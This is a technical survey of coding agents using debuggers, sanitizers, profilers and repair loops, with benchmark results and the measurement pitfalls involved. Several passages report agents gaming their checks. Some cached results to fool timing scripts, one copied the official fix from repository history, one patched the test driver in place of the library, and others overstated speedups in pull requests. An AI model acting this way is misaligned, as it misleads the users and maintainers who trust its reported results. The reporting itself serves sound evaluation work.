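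Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, give a short example with pdb, the debugger that comes with Python. A script loads a table of passengers from the Titanic and computes the median of the column `Price`. It crashes because the table has no column with that name, and the error message doesn't list the names that do exist. The agent finds the right name in four steps:

1. `b 10` sets a breakpoint at line 10, where the crash occurs.
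2. `c` runs the program up to that line.
3. `p df.columns` prints the column names, which include `prix`.
4. The agent changes `Price` to `prix`, and the script prints the median.

A line in the script printing the column names would have given the same information. Most of the disagreement about debuggers is over whether they offer a model anything it can't get from print statements.

### A debugger after five rewrites

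Yuan and colleagues compared three simple agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The first could view files, rewrite lines and run the tests. The second also had pdb from the start. The third received pdb only after its fifth rewrite, because on a set of short exercises, most successes had come from the early rewrites and almost none from the last few. Each agent was limited to 50 steps and ten rewrites, and could read the tests. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

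| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

Every model did better with a debugger introduced late than with none. GPT-4o did slightly worse with a debugger from the start, though the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. On the short exercises, which had simple code, the debugger did not clearly help, and GPT-4o's score fell from 76.4% to 69.7%.

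None of these agents had a shell. Without pdb, an agent could look at a variable only by using one of its ten rewrites to add a print statement. The gains therefore show that seeing the program's state helps, but not that a debugger is better than running small scripts.

### Running code or stepping through it

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, gave agents both options. They planted 610 single-line faults, such as a number that is off by one, in 144 short Python solutions to LeetCode problems. They then rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behavior, for example by restructuring loops or adding dead code, which made it harder for a model to rely on solutions it had seen in training. The agent had to name the faulty line but didn't have to fix it.

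Each agent worked under three conditions. It had no tools, or it could run its own scripts and use a debugger if it wanted to, or it had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence with them before answering. These are the results on the rewritten programs:

| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Tools urged | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 2,000 → 3,300 → 55,000 |
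| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 5,000 → 38,300 → 73,500 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1,700 → 4,900 → 32,200 |

Optional tools added 1.5 points for Luna and 1.3 for Qwen. Urging the agents to use the tools added at most another 0.6 points but raised token use to between 14.7 and 27.0 times the level without tools. When tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of attempts. Sol and Qwen nearly always wrote a short script instead, usually one that called the faulty function with chosen inputs. Luna used no tool in 87.9% of attempts.

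These programs left little room for improvement. Most of the original solutions had fewer than 25 lines, and each faulty program came with a full description and exactly one fault. In a large project, a bug can depend on data that passes through many files, and a model may not be able to work out the data's values by reading the code. An earlier test by Daxerer, in which models repaired disguised LeetCode programs, suggests that weaker models have more to gain. Optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's score from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

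### A debugger in place of the shell

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran the comparison on whole repositories, using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a shell, and the other had pdb and a restricted way to run Python for setup. Both had the same model, prompts, budget and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. In early trials the pdb agent often edited files without inspecting the program's state, so the scaffold blocked its edits until at least one debugger command had succeeded. Both agents could run the tests that graded them, so their scores are not comparable with ordinary SWE-bench results.

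An agent that solves fewer tasks can still be useful if it solves different ones. A single run of each agent seemed to show such a difference, but an agent also solves somewhat different tasks each time it runs. Magnuson and colleagues separated the two effects with a measure they call pass_X@k, the chance that at least one of *k* different agents succeeds when each has one run. With two agents and three recorded runs of each, the estimate for one task is

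pass_X@2 = 1 − (3 − a)(3 − b) / 9

where a and b are the numbers of successful runs. If the shell agent solved a task once and the debugger agent solved it twice, the estimate is 1 − (2 × 1)/9, or about 78%. The average over all tasks can then be set against the ordinary pass@2 of two shell runs, which allows the same number of attempts.

| Model | One shell run | One debugger run | Two shell runs | One run of each |
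|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 550B | 56.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

For both models, a second shell run helped more than a debugger run. With GPT-OSS, the debugger agent also used about twice as many tokens per solved task as the shell agent. Magnuson and colleagues also tested the shell agent with pdb added. It scored 58.1% with Nemotron and 57.9% with GPT-OSS, at most 1.4 points above the shell alone.

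The result covers two open models, and Nemotron's training data included some material from SWE-bench Verified. Only 22 of the 500 official fixes touch three or more files, so the benchmark has few of the large bugs where a debugger might help most. In an early run, the shell agent searched the repository's history, found the official fix and applied it, so the researchers had to remove that history.

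### Delegation and training

Changing how the model works with the debugger has improved repair in some experiments. In Debug2Fix, the main agent passes a question to a sub-agent, a separate loop with its own record, which operates the debugger and returns a short answer. Magnuson and colleagues report that, in the Debug2Fix experiments on Java bugs, delegation improved repair, while giving the main agent the debugger directly left the results of two of three models unchanged and made the third's worse. The sub-agent keeps the long exchange with the debugger out of the main agent's record, which may explain the difference. Magnuson and colleagues did not see this gain in their own pilot of a similar design. Their agent with a debugging sub-agent solved 262 tasks with Nemotron and 269 with GPT-OSS, compared with 278 and 292 for the shell agent, with one run each.

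SWE-PDB trained the model instead. It also reports that untrained models seldom used pdb's commands for inspecting a running program, and that training significantly improved both the use of these commands and the repair results. This suggests that the debugger's poor results come partly from unfamiliarity, since models have had far more practice with shell commands.

The debugger's interface also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built InspectCoder, in which one of two agents controls the debugger through a software layer that tracks the debugger's state. Daxerer and colleagues cite InspectCoder's results, in which repair success fell from 67.9% to 25.7% without that layer. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues that agents need a debugger that returns summaries of the program's state, because existing debuggers expose it in small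 pieces.

JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* describes how agents such as Claude or Codex can already use an ordinary debugger to set breakpoints, step through code and read variables in the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. On present evidence, a debugger is worth providing alongside a shell when a small test script can't easily recreate the faulty state, and it is sensible to give the debugger to a sub-agent.

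### How a sanitizer reports a memory error

Programs in C and C++ can read or write past the end of a block of memory. Such a program may crash immediately, crash later in unrelated code, or continue with wrong data. The following lines contain an error of this kind:

```
1  int *scores = malloc(4 * sizeof(int));
2  for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
3      scores[i] = 0;
```

Line 1 reserves room for four numbers, but the loop writes five. The compiler normally accepts this code, and a test may pass. AddressSanitizer, the most common sanitizer for memory errors, adds a check to each memory access. With it, the program stops at the fifth write and prints the type of error, the line that made the write, the line that reserved the memory, and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress. Other sanitizers detect the use of memory that has no value yet, or operations whose result the language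 does not define.

For a memory bug, this report is much more precise than a failed test. However, it shows where the bad access happened, which may not be where the mistake is. Here the report points to line 3, but the fix belongs in line 2. In a real project, the two can be in different files.

### The repair loop

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, built a scaffold called Kumushi to find the mistake behind the crash. It receives the sanitizer report, the input that causes the crash and the source code, and then works as follows:

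1. The scaffold collects suspect functions. For 12 hours it makes small changes to the crashing input, keeps the versions that still cause a crash, and records which functions run each time. It adds the functions in the stack trace and others that handle related data.
2. It ranks the suspects and keeps the top 20.
3. The model receives the sanitizer report and the source code of these 20 functions. It can read the rest of the project, and it edits the code.
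4. After each edit, the scaffold rebuilds the program with AddressSanitizer, replays the crashing input and runs the project's existing tests.
5. If any check fails, the model receives the output and tries again. The run ends when all three checks pass, or after 150 turns.

The ranking in step 2 favors functions that several independent kinds of evidence point to. The score is

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

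where each term is the strength of one kind of evidence. Suppose a program uses memory that it has already released. In one of the researchers' examples, a function gets 0.85 for appearing in the stack trace and 0.95 for its part in reserving and releasing the memory. Its score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. A function with only the second kind of evidence can't score above 0.95, however much of it there is.

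Wang and colleagues tested four systems on 178 memory bugs from 30 C and C++ projects, all with GPT-5.2. PatchAgent starts from the sanitizer report and lets the model find the fault by reading code. LoopRepair predicts where to edit with symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out how they affect the program. OpenAI's Codex also received the crashing input and the tests. A patch counted as plausible if it passed the three checks and stopped the crashes that 12 hours of varied inputs produced.

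| System | Plausible patches | Average token cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 2.2% | $0.30 |
| PatchAgent | 71.9% | $0.16 |
| Kumushi | 85.4% | $4.02 |
| Codex | 86.0% | $0.86 |

LoopRepair's score is weak evidence about its method, because its symbolic execution tool produced usable output for only 5 of the 178 bugs. Kumushi clearly beat PatchAgent but did no better than Codex, which had no list of suspected bug locations.

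Both systems produced a plausible patch for 144 bugs, and three expert raters compared each pair without knowing which system had written which patch. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the other 37 pairs as equal. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's plausible patches repaired the underlying mistake, compared with 77.8% of Codex's, though that gap alone could be due to chance. Kumushi's prompt also contained guidelines on what makes a good fix, which Codex did not receive, so the preference may not come entirely from the ranking. Kumushi spent nearly five times as much on tokens, not counting the computing time for varying the inputs.

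A bug in the audio library libsndfile shows how Kumushi's list can help. The library wrote past the end of a buffer when an audio file's header gave an impossible block size. Codex worked out that the library should check the size when it reads the header. Codex then read more code, dropped most of that check and added limits inside the loop that crashed. The function that reads the header was at the top of Kumushi's list, and Kumushi's patch rejected the bad size in that function.

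The list failed on a bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. The bug was in the code that translates Ruby into internal instructions, which had finished running long before the crash, and none of Kumushi's evidence led back to it. Codex wrote a small program to display the instructions, found that one had shifted by a byte, and fixed the translation. A general agent with a shell can write the analysis tool it needs, which is one reason a ready-made debugger adds so little.

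### From the right file to a working fix

Locating a memory bug is often not enough to fix it. *MemRepair* (Liu, Lian et al., 2026) tested several scaffolds with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 C and C++ bugs, using sanitizer output as feedback. OpenHands, with a tool that ran the benchmark's check and returned the results, solved 38.5%. It edited all the right files for 126 bugs but failed to fix 61 of those.

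The researchers' own loop solved 36.0% of bugs when feedback told the model only whether to look elsewhere or revise the patch in the same place. It solved 58.0% with a store of past repairs, including failed patches and the changes that later made them work. These failed and corrected patches were the most useful part of the store, and the system solved 50.5% with them alone. Some of the stored repairs came from other bugs in the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller for a project without similar repairs to learn from. The systems could also run the grading check while working, so these are not scores on hidden tests.

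### Finding and fixing without human help

Kumushi starts with a known crash. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US research agency DARPA, systems had to both find and repair bugs without human help. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the 2025 final. It found 43 of the 70 bugs that counted, in open-source projects written in C and Java.

ATLANTIS reruns each input that seems to cause a crash and compares stack traces to remove duplicates before it starts the patching agents. This saves money and helps avoid the contest's penalty for submitting several patches for one bug. Incorrect patches also lowered a team's score, so ATLANTIS tested each patch in a copy of the contest's environment before submitting it. Its logs record 47 patches, of which 41 passed (87.2%), including 25 of 26 for C projects and 15 of 20 for Java projects. The logs are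 incomplete, and the official score also depended on a later review by people.

### A patch that changed the wrong program

A patch can pass a replay of the crashing input without fixing the bug. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou et al., 2026) describes one such patch, which PatchAgent produced for a video decoding library. The library wrote past the end of a buffer. Fuzzing, which means running code on large numbers of generated inputs, had exposed the crash, with a small program called a fuzz driver passing each input to the library. PatchAgent changed how the driver calculates its buffer sizes, which stopped the crash but left the library just as faulty for every other program that uses it.

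A scaffold can prevent this mistake by making the driver and the tests read-only. The contest rules for ATLANTIS banned changes to both, and debug-gym has a setting for protecting files. But a model could still remove a feature of the library itself.

Zheng and colleagues therefore restrict the patch much more tightly. Their system, CodeMechanic, only adds a guard just before the dangerous memory access. The guard ends the program if the address is outside the valid block. To write it, the model searches the source code and a debugger paused at the crash for expressions that give the address and the start and end of the block. The scaffold checks these expressions against the sanitizer's data. The guard is temporary, since the program still stops on the bad input and developers still have to fix the bug.

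On 101 bugs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to five attempts each, the researchers counted the patches that passed the replay and then read them all:

| System | Passed the replay | Acceptable on reading | Equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |

CodeMechanic produced the most acceptable patches, but a third of those that passed the replay were still wrong. Some guards allowed too small a range and would stop the program on valid inputs. Others contained a memory address or a size copied from the debugger session, which could be different the next time the program runs. The model sometimes used such values despite instructions to avoid them. A scaffold that shows a model live debugger values should therefore search each patch for literal addresses, and run the patched program on valid inputs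 as well as on the input that caused the crash.

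## Using profilers and benchmarks to make code faster

A profiler measures where a program spends its running time. For example, it might show that a program spends 50 of its 60 seconds in one function that converts dates. A benchmark, or timing script, runs the whole program on a fixed workload and records how long it takes. A scaffold can use both measurements as feedback, in the same kind of loop it uses for compilers and tests.

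Speed is a harder target than correctness because a timing doesn't show how much faster the program could be. A repair loop can stop when all the tests pass, but a program that now runs twice as fast might run ten times as fast with a different algorithm. An optimization loop also needs tests to check that the faster program gives the same results as the old one.

Current agents are usually better at keeping code correct than at making it faster. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), 94.3% of 4,068 optimization steps by various models gave correct output. Of the steps that did not earn full credit, 88.2% were correct but no faster than the reference solution.

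### Timings that vary by chance

The same program takes a different time on each run. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites a test with 500 pairs of identical programs, in which one copy appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the other on average and 1.91 times as fast in the top 5% of pairs. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on the causes, including the order in which the build process joins a program's parts, which can make a real speedup look like a slowdown. On rented cloud machines, researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only if they ran the old and new code on the same machine in random order.

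A scaffold should time both versions of the code several times on one machine, alternating between them, and compare the medians. Otherwise the model may build on a speedup that was due to chance.

### The speedup ratio

A program's speedup is its old running time divided by its new one. To judge an agent, researchers compare its speedup with the one a human expert achieved on the same code:

speedup ratio = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

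Suppose a script takes 60 seconds. An expert's change cuts this to 6 seconds, a 10-fold speedup, and the agent's change cuts it to 15 seconds, a 4-fold speedup. The speedup ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert. OpenHands (2026) uses a similar case to explain the choice of this ratio over a pass/fail score, which would count a 1.1-fold speedup as a success even though an expert had reached 10-fold.

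Two benchmarks use this ratio on real projects, mostly Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. *GSO* (2025) has 102 tasks taken from experts' optimizations. The agent receives a script to speed up, and hidden tests measure its patch on other uses of the same function. The score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks in which a single attempt is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup, so the agent in the example above would get no credit.

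SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and gives partial credit based on the ratio of the agent's speedup to an expert's. It averages these ratios with the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. For three tasks with ratios of 1, 1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + 10), or 0.25. An incorrect patch scores as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so it lowers the score most on tasks where the expert's speedup was large.

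### Scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency

Qi and colleagues recount that in 2025, agents solved under 5% of GSO and reached less than 0.23 times the experts' speedup on SWE-fficiency. Scores have since risen. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, but no newer models. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* listed only one model, MiniMax M3, at 0.348.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked how far such scores can be trusted by running the experts' own patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of the 102 GSO patches, 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency patches and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf patches met their benchmark's qualifying rule in every run. SWE-Perf's timings were no noisier than the others, but its median expert patch changed the running time by only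 0.03%, so tiny variations could hide the effect.

The scoring rule also matters, because SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean gave the ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score. Chen and colleagues compared eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which ranked 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite order. A gap of a few points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

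These benchmarks may also be nearing saturation. For 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that stayed valid, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert patch. A single agent does so on far fewer tasks, but the expert patches no longer mark the limit of what models can do.

### Profile, edit and measure

The agents in these tests already had a simple measuring loop. The prompt that Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces tells the model to write a script that times the example, edit the code, and run the script again to confirm the gain. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, found that agents still missed the slow part of the code, stopped after the first modest speedup, or tested too little. Their scaffold, PerfAgent, takes these jobs away from the model:

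1. The scaffold runs the workload for ten seconds. A profiler records 100 times a second which functions are running, and functions that use a lot of time appear in many of the records.
2. The scaffold discards the records from the setup phase, and a separate model call turns the rest into a short summary. For each slow function, the summary gives the time spent in the function itself and the time including the functions it calls.
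3. The agent, built on mini-SWE-agent, reads the summary and edits the code until it submits a patch.
4. The scaffold rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the patch could affect. If anything fails, the error output goes back to the agent.
5. If everything passes, the scaffold times the workload, profiles the new code and asks the agent to continue. The agent can submit up to five patches.
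6. The scaffold hands over the fastest correct patch, which need not be the last.

One GSO task is to speed up NumPy's function for replacing text in arrays of strings. GPT-5.1's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speedups of 1.40 and 2.36. The new profile showed that much of the time still went to NumPy's C code, which created a separate object for every string. The third patch replaced that code with a dedicated C function and reached 5.56. The fourth removed a repeated measurement of string lengths and reached 5.87. The fifth reached only 5.85, so the scaffold returned the fourth. OpenHands, without this feedback, stopped at its first shortcut. Python's built-in profiler would not have helped, because it doesn't measure what happens inside C code.

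The next table shows how each kind of feedback changed GPT-5.1's results. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a subset of 100 tasks. "Matched" is the share of tasks with a correct patch that reached 95% of the expert's speedup without cheating.

| Scaffold | GSO, correct | GSO, matched | SWE-fficiency-Lite, correct | SWE-fficiency-Lite, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 88.2% | 19.6% | 82% | 26% |
| Codex | 89.2% | 17.7% | 80% | 39% |
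| Loop with timings only | 91.2% | 29.4% | 80% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and tests | 96.1% | 20.6% | 93% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and profiles | 95.1% | 34.4% | 83% | 57% |
| PerfAgent, with all three | 96.1% | 39.2% | 90% | 74% |

Asking the agent to continue after its first success helped on both benchmarks, even when its only feedback was a timing. Tests without profiles made more patches correct but didn't make more of them fast. On GSO, the number of matched tasks fell from 30 to 21, perhaps partly because a failed test uses up one of the five submissions. Tests helped with speed once the agent also had profiles, probably because profiles led it to attempt larger changes that break more easily. PerfAgent edited C, C++, Cython or Rust code in 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands.

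Extra attempts don't explain PerfAgent's gain. When the researchers ran OpenHands five times per task and used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, it matched the expert on 26.5% of GSO at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent cost $2.88. An agent with instructions in its prompt on how to use the profiler also fell short, matching the expert on only 16.7%. With the open model Kimi K2, PerfAgent raised the GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%, since the model often couldn't carry out the changes that the profile suggested.

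The SWE-fficiency-Lite scores need more caution than the GSO scores. SWE-fficiency measures speed with the same script the agent works on, so the agent can tune its code to that script. GSO's hidden tests make this harder.

Garg and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 on 81 performance bugs in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Qi and colleagues report that the agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes.

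### When the agent games the clock

An agent can easily cheat on a speed score by storing the answer. Timing scripts often run the same workload many times and report the average time. If the code saves the result of the first run and returns it afterwards, the average falls sharply although the computation itself is no faster.

In the PerfAgent experiments, the timings-only version of the loop first scored 62% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, but 18 of its 100 patches were hacks, and 14 of those stored results or kept other state between runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment and timed only the first run, hacks fell to three. The single timing was slightly noisier, by less than 3% of the running time on average, which is a small drawback given that it removed the incentive to keep state between runs.

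### Bottlenecks outside the code

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 32 whole scientific programs, with no expert patch to match. Each agent had eight hours per program, and its score is the average share of running time it saved, with zero for an incorrect program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code led with 67.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex with 49.2%. All 16 agents produced correct programs for at least 26 of the 32 tasks, so they differed mainly in how much they sped the programs up.

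A program's speed can depend heavily on its build and run settings. Liu and colleagues ran the same source code, one agent's version of the molecular simulator GROMACS, under four settings, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. In another program, an agent's code for sharing work between processor cores took 11 minutes with the default number of threads, because the program detected all 192 of the machine's processors. With four threads it took 1.5 seconds. A profile of the source code may not reveal such causes, so a scaffold should let the model change the build and run settings as well as the code. Agents tuned the compiler or the build in only 40 of 476 runs.

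In the same study, agents that measured speed succeeded more often, but measuring may not have been the reason. Across 480 runs with five earlier agents, the share that produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast was 11.5% when the agent never timed anything, 37.1% when it used timing commands, and 44.6% when it used a profiler. But agents measured more on some tasks than on others, and stronger models may also measure more. After adjusting for task and model, timing was associated with a score 4.4 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. PerfAgent is better evidence for profiling because it kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only the feedback.

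### Keeping the best turn

A later version of a program is often slower than an earlier one. Liu and colleagues compared several correct versions from each of 31 runs. One correct version replaced another 70 times. The new version was faster in 36 of those cases, and in only 26 was it the fastest so far in its run. A scaffold that submits whatever the model wrote last will therefore often submit a slower program than one it already had.

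In a few lines of code, the scaffold can save every version that passes the tests, along with its running time, and return the fastest at the end. Timings vary, so the version with the shortest time may just have had a lucky run, which becomes more likely as the number of versions grows. Timing the best two or three again before choosing corrects for this and adds little work.

### GPU kernels, in one call and in a loop

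A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor across many threads at once. Kernels do most of the computation in machine learning, and few programmers can write fast ones. Most kernels are written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors.

KernelBench has 250 tasks, each starting from working code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A model has to write custom kernels that give the same output in less time. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train ByteDance's model Seed1.6 to do this in a loop of up to 200 turns, with tools for compiling, testing and profiling. The paper compared it with a version trained to answer in one call. The speed baseline was `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimizer.

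| Model | How it worked | Correct | Faster than `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, trained for one call | One call | 77.1% | 14.1% |
| Seed1.6, without this training | Loop | 74.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Loop | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Seed1.6, trained in the loop | Loop | 98.8% | 96.8% |

In the paper, the gap between 14.1% and 96.8% measures what the loop adds, but it also includes the effect of training the model to use the loop. The second row partly separates the two. Without that training, the same model in the same loop was faster on only 27.2% of the tasks, so most of the gain depended on learning to use the feedback. Each score in the loop also comes from the fastest correct kernel of the run, which is a form of keeping the best turn.

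More tools don't always help. *PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two full coding agents with a plain loop in which the model writes a kernel, receives the errors and timings, and rewrites it. Each method had eight evaluations per run and four runs per task. The tasks were one matrix multiplication and four versions of attention, the main operation in a language model. Causal versions let each token use only earlier ones, and backward versions compute the corrections for training. The table gives the median speed relative to expert-written GPU libraries, where 1 means equal speed.

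| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain loop | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Antigravity | GPT-5.6 Sol, plain loop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0.505 | 0.583 | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| Attention | 0.584 | 0.425 | 0.682 | 0.565 |
| Causal attention | 0.560 | 0.413 | 0.805 | 0.581 |
| Attention, backward | 0.240 | 0.053 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Causal attention, backward | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.214 | 0.116 |

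With both models, the plain loop beat the agents on all four attention tasks, and the agents used 3.3 to 5.8 times as many tokens. With four runs per cell, any one gap could be due to chance, but the pattern held for both models and both agents. A likely reason is that the agents' ability to search files added little, since the prompt already contained more than 20,000 tokens of documentation on the processor and the kernel was a new program with no existing project around it.

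### An agent that did worse than one call

Tsou and Wu (2026), in *Correct First, Fast Second*, built a scaffold around a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for 30 KernelBench tasks. The same model analysed the task, looked up advice on CUDA, wrote the kernel and interpreted the errors, in up to three turns. This first version produced one correct kernel (3%), whereas a single call to the model per task produced nine (30%).

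The instructions were too ambitious. They required custom kernels for every task, and the analysis recommended advanced techniques that the model couldn't get to compile. The model kept passing a nonexistent argument to the function that loads a kernel. After a failure, it tried the same kind of thing again, and a broken attempt could replace an earlier working one.

Tsou and Wu made four changes:

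- The prompts now ask for a correct kernel first, allow ordinary PyTorch functions for the heavy computation, and give the exact form of the loading function.
- The model writes four candidates per turn, and the scaffold compiles, tests and times them all.
- The scaffold submits the best turn, ranking first by correctness, then by whether the code compiles, then by speed.
- The scaffold stops any kernel after 240 seconds. One kernel with an endless loop had blocked a run for 14 hours.

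The repaired agent solved nine tasks, the same number as a single call, even though it made up to 12 times as many calls to write kernels. The best method used a single prompt that included a profile of the original code and a rule to leave the heavy operations to the existing libraries.

| Method | Single operations, of 10 | Chains of operations, of 10 | Whole networks, of 10 | Total, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
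| One call | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| One call with a profile and the rule | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Up to three turns with feedback | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Repaired agent | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The agent was the only method that solved any chain of operations, but it lost four easy tasks, partly because the analysis led the model to write custom kernels it didn't need. These counts are small, so the differences could be due to chance. The number of candidates per turn had the clearest effect. The repaired agent fell back to 3% with one candidate, but reached 27% with two, 30% with four and 33% with eight. For this model, most of the benefit came from testing several candidates. A later section covers when that works better than repair. Even the correct kernels were slightly slower on average than plain PyTorch, because a 7B model can't write faster code for heavy operations than PyTorch's libraries already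 provide.

### Evolutionary search

The loops described so far improve one program at a time, so the result depends on early choices. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (Ju, 2026), Codex and Claude Code sped up a GPU search for neighboring points, used in tracking particles. The main run made the program 1.6 times as fast. An independent rerun followed a different series of ideas and produced an even faster program.

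Evolutionary search keeps many versions alive. It is the same loop of writing and measuring, with an archive in place of a single current program:

```
archive = the original program and its running time

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = a few programs from archive, chosen mostly for speed
    child = call the model with the parents, their times and the task
    if child passes the tests:
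        add child and its running time to archive

hand over the fastest program in archive
```

The model changes or combines the parents. Because some slower programs stay in the archive, the search can return to an idea that didn't help at first. For example, one change to a quantum circuit simulator from Accelerate Bench delayed loading large libraries until the program needed them. Alone, this change made the program 1.01 times as fast. After another change sent more circuits to a fast method that did not need those libraries, the same delay made the program about 6.4 times as fast. A loop that tried the delay first and kept only clear improvements would have discarded it.

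In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a model proposes edits to programs and automatic evaluators score them. EvoEngineer applied the method to CUDA kernels later that year, and Kernel-Smith followed in 2026. The score can be running time or any other number that a program can compute. The method has to evaluate every edited program, so it suits problems where evaluation is quick and reliable.

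A long search will also find any weakness in the evaluator. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer used evolutionary search with an archive of kernels. Dai and colleagues cite a post about one of its kernels, which had a reported 150-fold speedup but was three times slower when someone timed it. Tsou and Wu note that the same group later found loopholes in existing kernel benchmarks and published a more robust one. PerfAgent's precautions, hidden inputs and timings that stored results can't distort, are therefore even more important in a long search.

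### Speed fixes in real projects

Agents also submit speed fixes to real projects as pull requests, proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 such fixes by six agents in 582 GitHub projects and found that only 11% included a performance test or a benchmark. Some of the others reported a measurement in the description, but a maintainer can't easily repeat it without the script that produced it.

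Maintainers seldom seemed to check the speedups that agents reported. In one case, the agent Devin reported that a function for finding free calendar slots now took 70 milliseconds instead of about 6 seconds. Two maintainers reviewed the change and merged it in just over an hour, and neither reported running the measurement again. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they decided on. The agent's record in the project was a better predictor of whether a fix would be merged than the fix's tests or measurements.

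The researchers then ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three improved less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered. The claims held up for only six of 23 rejected fixes that reported a measurement, but this evidence is weaker because the check used three runs each and workloads mostly written by an agent.

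*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that both human and agent pull requests commonly mention some validation but rarely give numbers. A scaffold that has timed the old and new code during its loop could easily improve on this by attaching the timing script, the number of runs and both medians to the pull request. The maintainer could then repeat the measurement with one command.

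## Revising a failed attempt or sampling a new one

When a program fails its checks, the scaffold can use the next model call either for self-repair, which shows the model the failed code and its error, or for resampling, which starts again from the task alone. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the repair loop as

c₀ = M(x)

cᵢ = M(x, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁)

where M is the model, x is the problem, cᵢ is the code from round i, and eᵢ is the error that this code produced. In resampling, every round is cᵢ = M(x). The model has to pick its tokens with some randomness for this to work, because otherwise it returns the same program each time.

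A repair loop with five attempts will nearly always beat a single call, since it has four more chances to succeed. An experiment that tests whether the feedback itself helps has to compare repair with resampling at the same budget. Counting tokens is fairer than counting programs, because a repair call also processes the old code and the error, and the model often writes an explanation before the new code.

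### What extra attempts can achieve

If each attempt at a problem passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. The formula applies to one problem at a time. For a benchmark, it has to be worked out for each problem and then averaged. Suppose p is 0.9 for half of the problems and 0.1 for the other half. With five attempts, the chance is 99.999% for an easy problem and 41% for a hard one, so the average is about 70%. Putting the mean p of 0.5 into the formula gives 97%, which is far too high. Extra attempts add little on the easy problems, because the model usually solves those on its first try, and more than half of the hard problems are still unsolved after five.

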